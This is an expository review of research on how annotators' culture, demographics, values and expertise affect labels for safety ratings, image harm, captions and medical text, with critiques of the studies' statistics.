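*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 173 annotators, recruited in India and the United States, judged the chatbot's last reply against 24 safety criteria. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings instead of the usual three to five, which allows a firmer comparison between the two countries.

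Some of the replies look harmless. In one conversation reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, the user says they are fine and the chatbot responds that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Annotators had to say whether the reply was unsafe for any reason, from violence to misinformation. The question is so broad that people could disagree about what counts as unsafe, as well as about the reply.

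Aroyo and colleagues devoted most of their paper to a second set of 350 conversations because its annotators were better balanced. Those annotators were all American, so this analysis can't show differences between countries. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), a related study of chatbot conversations, did find significant differences between annotators from different regions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports a multilevel re-analysis of the Indian and American ratings, in which country interacts with characteristics such as gender and ethnicity.

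### Harmful images

For images, the most detailed evidence concerns ethnic groups rather than countries. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for 1,000 pictures that image generators had produced from prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The researchers favoured pictures on which an earlier panel of trained raters had disagreed. They recruited 637 annotators through Prolific and spread them almost evenly over 30 groups defined by gender, generation and ethnicity. Each annotator rated about 50 pictures on a scale from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the picture and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

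Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, give the average scores:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Rastogi and colleagues express the same differences as probabilities, where 0.50 means no difference. For harm to self, the probability that a Black annotator gave a higher score than a White one was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. There was almost no difference between generations, with a probability of 0.503 for the youngest annotators compared with the oldest.

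The gaps were also narrower for harm to others, where the probability fell to 0.53 for Black and White annotators and to 0.52 for women and men. People seem to agree more about what would upset others than about what upsets them. A developer who asks only whether other people would find a picture harmful will therefore record less of the difference between groups.

Women and non-White annotators reacted more strongly, but probably not because the harmful pictures more often showed people like them. The differences hardly changed when Wang and colleagues compared women and men without the 350 sexual or gender-related pictures, and White and non-White annotators without the 200 pictures about race or nationality.

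Small differences in average scores can still change some labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the usual practice of asking five people to rate each picture by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, 100 times. They then counted the pictures that the group flagged as unsafe and the others passed in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the others passed. A developer who had recruited only from outside the group would probably have labelled those pictures safe.

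DIVE's annotators also wrote 5,372 optional comments explaining their scores. These show that people who give the same score may object to different things. One prompt described a sleeping man with red paint on him, and many annotators marked the resulting picture as violent. Some wrote that he was covered in blood, while others pointed out that the prompt described it as paint. Annotators called another picture disturbing because the software had drawn a face badly. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, although their instructions were to concentrate on the picture.

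Some apparent disagreement about harm may therefore come from annotators judging different things. A developer could reduce it by asking separately about the prompt, the picture's content and the picture's quality. The comments don't represent all annotators equally, because a third of the annotators wrote none and the 90 who commented most wrote at least a third of the comments.

### Describing a photograph

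Annotators describing a photograph choose what to mention, and they may choose differently without disagreeing about any fact. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this choice varies with language. The study used 3,600 photographs from around the world, for which annotators had written original captions in many languages under the same instructions. It covers English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

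The researchers first had GPT-4 translate every caption into English, because software for analysing sentences works differently from language to language. Native speakers checked a sample of the translations, rated them 4.68 out of 5 on average, and judged that 98.4% of the important information had survived. The few corrections they suggested were mostly minor, such as "above" in place of "on".

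A language model then turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects in the caption, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, the scene graph of "a brown dog sleeping under a table" has two objects (dog and table), one attribute (brown) and one relation (sleeping under). If a second caption of the same photograph reads "a dog on a tiled floor", combining the two adds a third object (floor), another attribute (tiled) and another relation (on), but the dog still counts only once. Ye and colleagues also merged different words for the same thing, so that "sofa" and "couch" wouldn't count as two objects.

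They compared sets of captions in one language with sets of captions from three languages. These are the average numbers of distinct objects, relations and attributes per photograph:

| Captions in the set | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Japanese only | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| One language (average of seven) | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| English, French and Chinese | 3.71 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
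| Three languages (average of all combinations) | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

On average, the three-language sets contain 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. Ye and colleagues describe these percentages as the gain over English captions alone, but their table shows that they compare averages over all languages. Adding French and Chinese captions to English ones gives 43% more objects, 56% more relations and 86% more attributes.

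The table also shows that the Japanese captions alone name more attributes than the mixture of English, French and Chinese captions. A developer who wanted richer descriptions could therefore get part of the benefit by switching to a language whose annotators wrote more detailed captions.

A more serious problem with treating the gain as an effect of language is that the collection employed only two annotators per language, as Berger and Ponti (2024) point out in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*. Three captions in one language therefore include at least two by the same person, while three captions in different languages come from three people. Some of the 46% may come from adding people rather than languages. It is also impossible to tell whether the detailed Japanese captions reflect Japanese habits or those of two thorough annotators.

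Ye and colleagues found the same pattern, but weaker, in AI-written captions, where three-language sets named 21.9% more objects. At least some of the extra objects were really in the pictures. When the researchers counted only objects that appeared on an independent list for each image, the count for captions from Google's Vertex service rose from 1.55 with three English captions to 1.92 with one caption each in English, French and Chinese.

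The researchers then trained a separate copy of a captioning model on the translated captions from each language and tested every copy on captions from all seven. They scored the results with SPICE, which measures how much the content of two captions overlaps on a scale from 0 to 1. On test captions translated from Japanese, the copy trained on Japanese captions scored 0.27 and the copy trained on English ones scored 0.23. These scores are for captions generated by Vertex, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for human captions. Since all the captions were in English, the models must have learned differences in what the captions mentioned or in how the translations phrased it. With human captions, they may also have learned the habits of the two people who wrote in each language.

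### What everyone mentions, and what only some people do

Berger and Ponti analysed captions of the same photographs in 31 languages and found many similarities in what the captions mentioned. When a photograph contained an animal, 69% of captions mentioned it on average, compared with 67% for food and 66% for people. Few captions in any language mentioned jewellery (7%) or clocks and watches (9%). Captions in different languages differed most in how often they mentioned the background, especially the sky, plants or mountains. Speakers of neighbouring or related languages tended to mention similar things, but the correlations were weak.

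Berger and Ponti had only two annotators per language, so they turned to a much larger set of about 120,000 photographs. Each photograph had roughly five English captions and five Japanese ones, and about 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often as the English ones, and parts of the body 1.5 times as often. The English captions were more likely to mention furniture, buildings and kitchen utensils.

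This comparison has a different weakness, because the English annotators were told not to describe unimportant details and the Japanese annotators were not. That alone might explain why the Japanese annotators mentioned more clothes. But Japanese captions also mentioned clothing more often in the smaller collection, where everyone had the same instructions, so the instructions are unlikely to explain the difference. The larger set makes it unlikely that the difference comes from two individuals' habits. Together, the two collections are reasonable evidence of a real difference between Japanese and English captions.

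The location of a photograph also mattered, since annotators in all 31 languages mentioned more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking places than in those from English-speaking places. A developer who wants more varied descriptions may therefore benefit from collecting more varied photographs, even with the same annotators.

### Guessing incomes and drawing boxes

Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, compared annotators from seven ethnic groups on two tasks that have correct answers, at least in principle. In the first, 98 annotators looked at photographs of faces, estimated each person's income and rated how warm, competent, high in status and competitive the person seemed. The annotators' ethnicity affected their judgments of income, competence and status, but not of warmth or competitiveness. Their sex had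 a small effect on judgments of competence and no significant effect on the others.

Annotators couldn't tell a person's actual income from a face, so they relied on stereotypes, many of which they shared. The ethnicity and sex of the person in the photograph affected all five judgements, and Haliburton and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of the pictured person's ethnicity on estimated income depended on the annotator's own ethnicity. A varied pool of annotators doesn't help much against a stereotype they all hold, so it is better not to ask for labels that the picture can't support.

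In the second task, the answers were visible in the images. Another 210 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, drew boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in ten street scenes. The researchers scored how closely each box matched the one in the original dataset by dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. Scores could range from 0 for boxes that didn't overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Accuracy differed significantly between ethnic groups, but not between men and women. Ethnicity accounted for about 8% of the variation in this score, which the researchers class as a medium effect.

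Because the people who drew the original boxes could have been biased, Haliburton and colleagues repeated the analysis seven times, each time treating the boxes of a randomly chosen participant from a different ethnic group as correct. The conclusions stayed the same.

It is hard to see why ethnicity itself would affect how someone draws a box around a car. Haliburton and colleagues say the source of the difference is unclear and warn against concluding that some groups are better annotators in general. The groups may have differed in experience, equipment or attention, none of which the study controlled for. Each group had only 30 people, all of whom reported their own ethnicity, so a few careless or dishonest workers could have affected a group's average.

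The finding is also a poor argument for annotator diversity in this kind of task. Haliburton and colleagues recommend a diverse pool so that it always includes the most accurate group, but they concede that in their experiment a diverse pool would have been less accurate than that group alone. A developer who wants accurate boxes can test each applicant on a few images and hire those who do well, whatever their background.

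### Country is a rough stand-in for culture

Most of these studies record where annotators live or which ethnic group they belong to, and use that as a proxy for culture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they equate culture with nationality as a starting point. Davani and colleagues collected no information on caste because they wanted categories recognisable in every country. If higher-caste and lower-caste Indians reacted to a comment in opposite ways, their ratings would cancel out in India's average, and India might look like a country where nobody reacted strongly.

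Very small groups make it even harder to generalise about a country. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) had three annotators from Nigeria and three from India relabel English dialogues that Western annotators had already judged for safety. They also asked them to explain their labels, which can reveal whether an annotator was applying a local norm or had misread the text. But three annotators are too few to show how common such a norm is among more than 200 million Nigerians.

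Differences between recruitment platforms can also look like differences between countries. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African annotators on Prolific, their Americans on Mechanical Turk and their Singaporeans on a service called Tictag. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, which could be due to the country or the platform. The comparison with mixed groups can't settle which, because mixing the nationalities also mixed the platforms. Platform can't explain everything, since British and American annotators agreed unusually often despite being recruited on different ones. But Aroyo and colleagues found that safety ratings of chatbot conversations differed between platforms as well as between regions. Separating the two effects would require recruiting from the same platforms in every country.

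People who label data online are not typical of their countries. D3CODE accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well, which excludes most of the population of Brazil or China. Its Chinese annotators gave by far the lowest ratings, but more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country. Davani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or that particular group of people.

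The regional differences remained when the researchers left out China. Annotators from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find fewer comments offensive, but this pattern was statistically significant only without China (p = 0.005, compared with p = 0.18 with China included).

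## How much of the disagreement does an annotator's background explain?

On current evidence, an annotator's background explains only a small part of the disagreement. Belonging to a group typically accounts for a few percent of the variation between annotators, and people within the same group differ far more than the groups do. Some researchers report clear effects of race, age or country, while others find almost none. Their findings differ partly because they use different statistical models and ask different questions. Some want to know what a group thinks, while others want to predict what one person will answer.

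### A model that separates groups from individuals

Suppose annotators from one country rate comments as more offensive than annotators from another. The countries may really differ, but the first country's pool might also happen to include a few very strict people, or its annotators might have received nastier comments. A multilevel model is a regression that estimates all these influences together. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use a model of this form:

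rating = baseline + group terms + annotator effect + item effect + residual

The baseline is the rating expected from a typical member of some reference group on a typical item. The group terms adjust the baseline for the annotator's age, gender, ethnicity or culture, and each adjustment is the same for everyone in the group and for every item. The annotator effect is how far one person tends to rate above or below others with the same background. The item effect is how far one item tends to score above or below the others. The residual is what remains, including the person's particular reaction to that item and any carelessness.

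Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, with a baseline of 1.2. An annotator comes from a slightly stricter country (+0.1), is strict herself (+0.6), and reads an unpleasant comment (+0.9), so the model predicts a rating of 2.8. If she gives the comment a 2, the residual is −0.8. When the labels are simply "safe" or "unsafe", the same kind of sum predicts the log-odds of "unsafe".

The model also estimates the variance of the annotator effects, which measures how much annotators differ in general strictness. If adding country to the model reduces this variance by 5%, country accounts for about 5% of the differences in strictness between annotators.

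### Cultural zones explain about 5% of the differences in strictness

Saakyan and colleagues asked whether culture still matters once a developer knows an annotator's age, gender and ethnicity. They collected 1,062 candidate records of safety datasets and related work. Only 8 datasets reported both where the annotators came from and their demographics, and none of the 8 had an annotator pool balanced by culture, ethnicity, age and gender together.

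The researchers measured culture with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. Countries close together on the map form cultural zones, which don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone. Where possible, the researchers assigned annotators to a zone by country of birth or longest residence, because recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country.

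They then tested whether adding the zones to a model that already included demographics improved its fit by more than chance would:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Did zones improve the fit? | Cut in variance between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated pictures | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot replies | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | Yes | 4.8% |
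| Severity | 66 kinds of harmful content | Yes | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | 2.1% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | The annotator's own chatbot conversations | Yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Harmfulness of generated pictures | No | None |

Adding zones to the model improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the variance between annotators by only 4.6% on average. Adding demographics instead of zones reduced it by a similar 5.3% on average.

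Even the 4.6% average depends heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames. Without it, the average falls to 2.7%. Each culture's annotators in that dataset rated a separate set of pictures, so if one culture's pictures were more stereotyped, its annotators would look stricter than they were.

The two failures have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the annotators came from a single zone, which left almost nothing to compare. DIVE's annotators were born in 50 countries, but all lived in Britain or the United States. Zones improved the fit for DIVE only when the model left out demographics, perhaps because ethnicity and country of birth give much the same information among people living in those two countries.

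A 5% cut is small but not negligible. If two equally large groups differed in average strictness just enough to produce it, a randomly chosen annotator from the stricter group would be stricter than one from the other group about 63% of the time.

### How many labels would a missing culture change?

A developer may care less about variance than about how many labels would change without annotators from a particular culture. Saakyan and colleagues estimated this by looking for "culturally sensitive" items, which only one part of the world would consider unsafe.

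They first divided countries into four quadrants according to which side of each axis each country falls on. For every item, they counted how many annotators in each quadrant voted "unsafe". On most rating scales, any score above the lowest counted as unsafe. A quadrant had to supply at least three votes on an item, and its voters couldn't all share a gender or age group (or, in some datasets, an ethnicity).

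Next they estimated the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. Before seeing any votes, they treated every possible share of "unsafe" answers as equally likely, and then updated on the votes. Three "unsafe" votes out of three give a probability of 94%, and two out of three give 69%. The score for a quadrant is

P(most of this quadrant says "unsafe") × P(most of each other quadrant says "safe")

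with one factor for every other quadrant that has enough votes. An item is culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5.

One comment in D3CODE complained that the Roman Catholic Church was taking decades to "wise up". All five annotators from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant rated it as offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. With only those two quadrants, the score is 0.984 × 0.998, or 0.98. Annotators can also split along the other axis, between survival and self-expression values. One post in CREHate praised Uganda's fight against "violent homosexuality". Of the 15 annotators from the secular, self-expressive quadrant, 11 labelled it hateful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival-oriented quadrant.

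On average, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive by this definition. The share was 11% to 14% in DIVE, DICES, D3CODE and CREHate, and 3% in Severity. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the average to about 3%.

Some items would pass the test even if culture made no difference. Suppose 20% of people everywhere would call an item unsafe, and two quadrants supply three votes each. The item has an 11% chance of counting as culturally sensitive. If people everywhere are evenly split, the chance is 22%. With eight votes per quadrant, the chance falls to 2% for the first item but rises to 26% for the evenly split one, because each quadrant's majority is still equally likely to go either way. Evenly split items are common in this kind of data, since D3CODE and DIVE looked for material that divides people.

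Lee and colleagues dealt with this problem in CREHate by comparing countries with randomly mixed groups of annotators. Saakyan and colleagues report no such comparison for their quadrants, so it is unclear how much of the 10% comes from culture. In the example with three votes per quadrant, the stricter threshold reduces the chance results from 11% and 22% to about 1% and 3%, but it also excludes real cultural differences on items with few votes.

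Saakyan and colleagues report culturally sensitive items in their table as a share of *all* items with enough votes, including the safe ones, but they write in their conclusion that datasets could miss about 10% of *unsafe* items. In DICES, 130 of the 990 conversations (13%) were culturally sensitive. One quadrant considered 127 conversations unsafe and the other 223, so at most 350 were unsafe according to either. The sensitive conversations therefore made up at least 37% of the unsafe ones.

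However, leaving out any one group of annotators would cause only some of these errors. In D3CODE, 289 of the 485 sensitive items were rated unsafe only by the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant. Leaving out that quadrant would change the labels of 6.5% of all items, compared with 0.3% for the secular, survival-oriented quadrant.

### A few strict people can look like a strict group

Pei and Jurgens argued in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) that background affects many kinds of labelling. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains labels from Americans who matched the national population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators, and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.41 points lower. People over 60 gave higher ratings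 than middle-aged people, but men and women didn't differ significantly.

Background also predicted how polite annotators found emails and how well they answered questions about a passage. People with graduate degrees, for example, did better on the reading task than people whose education ended with high school. Pei and Jurgens concluded that developers should collect labels from a demographically balanced pool.

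Their model included an item effect but no annotator effect, so it treated 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. A single strict Black annotator would count as 50 pieces of evidence that Black annotators are strict.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated the analysis of offensiveness with an annotator effect. The estimated differences between groups barely changed. For example, the gap between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19. But the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, became about 3.6 times as large, so none of the group differences was still statistically significant.

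If one person's ratings correlate at 0.24 after accounting for the items, then by the formula for the effective number of annotators, 50 of them are equivalent to only 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.24), or about four, independent ratings. A correlation of that size is enough to explain the large increase in standard errors.

With the annotator effect included, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a substantial one. To find out which, a developer would have to recruit more people, because extra ratings from the same 262 would help very little. Pei and Jurgens's results on politeness and reading come from the same kind of model and need the same check. The reading results are probably less vulnerable, since each person answered only ten questions.

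### Some group differences depend on the wording

Maurer and colleagues also ran a more demanding analysis of four datasets, testing hundreds of possible effects at once, including annotators' characteristics, features of the text, and combinations of the two. With so many candidates, some will look important by chance. The researchers therefore assumed that most effects are close to zero, using a horseshoe prior, which pulls weak or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero and leaves strong ones almost unchanged. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero.

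In POPQUORN, 7 of 455 effects survived, as did 15 of 677 in another dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. Most of these were features of the text, such as the number of words with negative associations, and none was an annotator characteristic on its own.

A few combinations survived, however. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the hate speech data, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. An analysis of age alone could miss this, because the two effects can offset each other.

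Such findings don't always carry over to new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators into two groups with similar backgrounds and analysed each separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups. For instance, an effect involving Egyptian annotators and abusive words appeared in just one. In the hate speech data, another surviving effect linked Hindu annotators to low ratings for comments full of misspellings and slang. The researchers attribute this link to chance in which annotators received which comments.

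Maurer and colleagues' analysis of D3CODE seems to conflict with that of Saakyan and colleagues, who found a clear effect of cultural zone in the same dataset. But Maurer and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They tested 816 effects on half of the annotators and shrank all the estimates towards zero, so their analysis could easily miss a real effect of a few percent.

### Group averages say little about individuals

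Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about a particular member. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

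The usual mistake with annotators is to assume that each person labels the way their group does on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White annotators, who may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but it doesn't follow that any given White annotator will.

Researchers tested whether background helps predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third version kept the extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random. If background helped, the version with real groups would predict labels better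 than the other two.

Adding annotators' real gender groups to the model did not reliably improve its predictions of their labels. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally, the basic model scored 62.2 for women's labels, the version with real gender groups 62.3, and the version with shuffled groups 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and no difference was statistically significant.

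Background information was unlikely to improve predictions much in this experiment, because each model already had about 17 labels from every annotator. Those labels probably revealed more about a person's judgment than age or gender could. A fairer test is to predict the labels of new annotators, for whom the model has no earlier labels.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Beyond Demographics* by training versions of a language model on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both.

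When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, the demographic details improved the predictions slightly. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. When the test used new annotators, neither the demographics nor the IDs made a noticeable difference. An ID number can't help predict the ratings of someone who wasn't in the training data, but the demographic details should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate politeness.

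The researchers found that the gain with familiar annotators was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, but there was no consistent gain for people who shared a common combination with many others. The likely explanation is that the model used an unusual profile to identify a person whose labels it had seen before.

All of these annotators were American, and the model received only four characteristics, so the result doesn't show whether knowing an annotator's country would help. But it fits the findings of a 2023 analysis of eight datasets by Deng and colleagues. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), they found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

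### Values may matter more than demographics

If age and gender predict a person's judgments poorly, the person's values might predict them better. Davani and colleagues asked D3CODE's annotators about their moral values as well as their backgrounds. According to Saakyan and colleagues' summary of that research, moral values predicted the labels better than demographics did.

Maurer and colleagues' analysis supports this. When they split D3CODE's annotators into halves, the only annotator characteristic that remained a predictor on its own in both halves was a moral value called "care". People who score highly on care think it is very important to protect vulnerable people from physical and emotional harm.

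In a separate dataset of toxic comments, the best predictors were even more specific. Annotators rated a comment as more toxic if they thought it should be removed, and less toxic if they were fine with seeing it. This is expected, because answering these questions is close to rating the toxicity again. A developer couldn't use the answers to choose annotators in advance.

Combining characteristics may also reveal more than examining each one separately. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan and colleagues found that combined groups judged chatbot replies differently, particularly when the groups combined race and gender. But combined groups quickly become small. Two genders, five ethnicities and four age bands make 40 groups, so a pool of 200 people would average five per group.

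Saakyan and colleagues point out that it is also expensive to survey every annotator's moral values and recruit accordingly. Recruitment platforms already record age and country, so these are convenient, if weak, stand-ins.

### A small group effect can still reverse a majority

Findings that seem to contradict each other can both be correct. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large group would call an item unsafe. Count each "unsafe" vote as 1 and each "safe" vote as 0:

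- Half of all votes are "unsafe", so the variance of the votes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01.
- Group membership explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance.

The other 96% of the disagreement is within the groups. Knowing an annotator's group raises your chance of guessing their vote correctly from 50% to 60%. Two annotators agree 52% of the time if they are from the same group and 48% if they are from different groups.

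The majority label still depends on which group the developer recruits, because most of the first group would call the item safe and most of the second would call it unsafe. If the developer recruits many annotators from one group, the stored label will almost always match that group's majority view.

Real data look much like this example. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about each item each demographic characteristic explained. The most that any characteristic explained was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and sharing a characteristic raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. If two equally large groups produced a 3.1-point gap in agreement, their shares of "offensive" votes would typically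 differ by about 18 percentage points per item, nearly as much as in the 40/60 example.

The same researchers explain why such differences are hard to see in individual votes. In the 40/60 example, one person's vote has a standard deviation of 0.49, much larger than the difference of 0.2 between the groups. Averaging 50 votes from one group reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 but doesn't shrink the difference between the groups, which is then easy to see.

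Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. When the researchers told models about each annotator's background and had them reason about it, accuracy on individual labels hardly changed (58.8%, compared with 58.7% without the information). But the average prediction for each item came closer to the annotators' real average, and the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

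Some of this improvement may not come from knowledge of particular groups. Mentioning a particular person may simply have led the models to predict more disagreement. Without the profiles, they predicted that annotators would agree almost unanimously that 37% of items were inoffensive. With the profiles, that share fell to 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%.

The 4% in the example is a share of the variance in votes on one item, whereas the roughly 5% that Saakyan and colleagues found is a share of the variance in annotators' general strictness across all the items they rated. If the first group were stricter on half of the items and the second group on the other half, always by 60% to 40%, group membership would explain 4% of the variance in votes on every item but none of the variance in general strictness. The group terms in Saakyan and colleagues' model apply equally to every item,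 so they can't capture group differences that vary from item to item. The interactions with wording that Maurer and colleagues found suggest that such differences exist.

Background is therefore useful for choosing a pool of annotators, but it is a poor predictor of how any one of them will label an item. A developer who recruits from only one country risks recording the wrong label on closely divided items, even if nationality explains very little of the disagreement. But the developer can't learn what Nigerians or older women think by hiring one of each. In the 40/60 example, the majority vote of five annotators from one group will differ from that group's majority view 32% of the time, and with 25 annotators it will differ 15% of the time.

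Most developers can't afford to have 25 people from every group rate every item, so they need to choose where variety matters most. Maurer and colleagues suggest matching annotators to the content, for example by having many women of different backgrounds rate comments that contain slurs against women.

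## When do experts label differently from lay people and from one another?

Experts and lay people differ most when a task requires knowledge that the item doesn't supply. If careful reading is enough to find the answer, a few lay annotators can often match one expert. Experts also disagree with one another, and discussion can't always resolve their disagreements because some judge by different standards.

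### Can several novices replace one expert?

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave the best-known evidence that lay people can match experts. Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item in five language tasks for which expert labels already existed. In one task, annotators read 100 headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions. The researchers judged these scores by their correlation with the average scores of five experts.

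A single expert's scores correlated with those of the other experts at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.42 for a single novice. Averaging the scores of four novices raised the correlation to 0.59. Two novices matched an expert on anger, disgust or sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. On fear, ten novices (0.69) fell just short of one expert (0.71). The results for anger, joy and surprise closely follow the usual formula for averaging correlated scores, and by that formula about 15 novices would match one expert on fear.

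This comparison is between a group of novices and one expert. Averaging improves experts' labels too, so four experts would presumably beat four novices. It is also unclear what experts know about the emotions in a headline that other readers don't.

The other four tasks needed little more than careful reading. In one, annotators decided whether a sentence such as "Oil prices drop" followed from another, such as "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7% of the pairs. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of pairs in parts of the same collection. In another task, workers chose the right meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority differed from the stored label only once, by nine votes to one, in a passage where the president of Egypt had been wrongly labeled as the head of a company.

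### Why studies of medical text disagree

Experts should have a larger advantage on medical text. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) tested this in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, using 975 sentences from medical abstracts, each with two highlighted terms. Fifteen crowd workers chose which of 12 relations, such as "treat" or "cause", held between the terms, and could choose more than one. A later paper on the same task, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), gives the example "Erythromycin failure in the treatment of syphilis in a pregnant woman", for which a reader could reasonably choose "treat", "contraindicate" or both.

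The researchers gave each relation a score from 0 to 1 based on how strongly the votes concentrated on it. For one sentence, ten votes for "cause" and five votes scattered over four other relations gave "cause" a score of 0.96. A relation counted as present if its score reached a chosen threshold.

The experts in this study were third-year medical students who had just taken a licensing exam, and only one of them judged each sentence. The crowd's labels were at least as good as theirs. The researchers measured quality with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and false relations. The crowd scored 0.91 for "cause" and 0.97 for "treat", while the students scored 0.84 and 0.91, though only the difference for "treat" was statistically significant. Models trained on the two sets of labels performed about equally well, scoring 0.64 each for "cause", and 0.85 (crowd) and 0.83 (students)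 for "treat".

As with the headlines, the crowd benefited from having several workers label each sentence. A model trained on the answers of one randomly chosen worker per sentence scored only 0.48 for "cause". The crowd's label scores were also calculated at the threshold that gave it the best results. The model's results for "treat" are a weak measure of label quality, since a model trained on labels that software generated from a medical database scored 0.86.

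The students and the crowd made different mistakes. The students tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even where the sentence didn't state them. For example, one sentence reported only that a man was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease. Students marked it as stating that one causes the other, which is medically correct. Crowd workers more often noticed a relation that was in the sentence but attached it to the wrong terms. Some read a sentence about "influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics" as saying that one of these drugs treats the other.

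Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, found that a model performed better when trained on labels from experts than on labels from crowd workers. Annotators read abstracts of clinical trials and highlighted the passages that described the treatments. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen abstracts had an F1 of 0.67 with expert labels and 0.61 with crowd labels. Training on the full set of almost 5,000 crowd-labelled abstracts raised the score to only 0.65.

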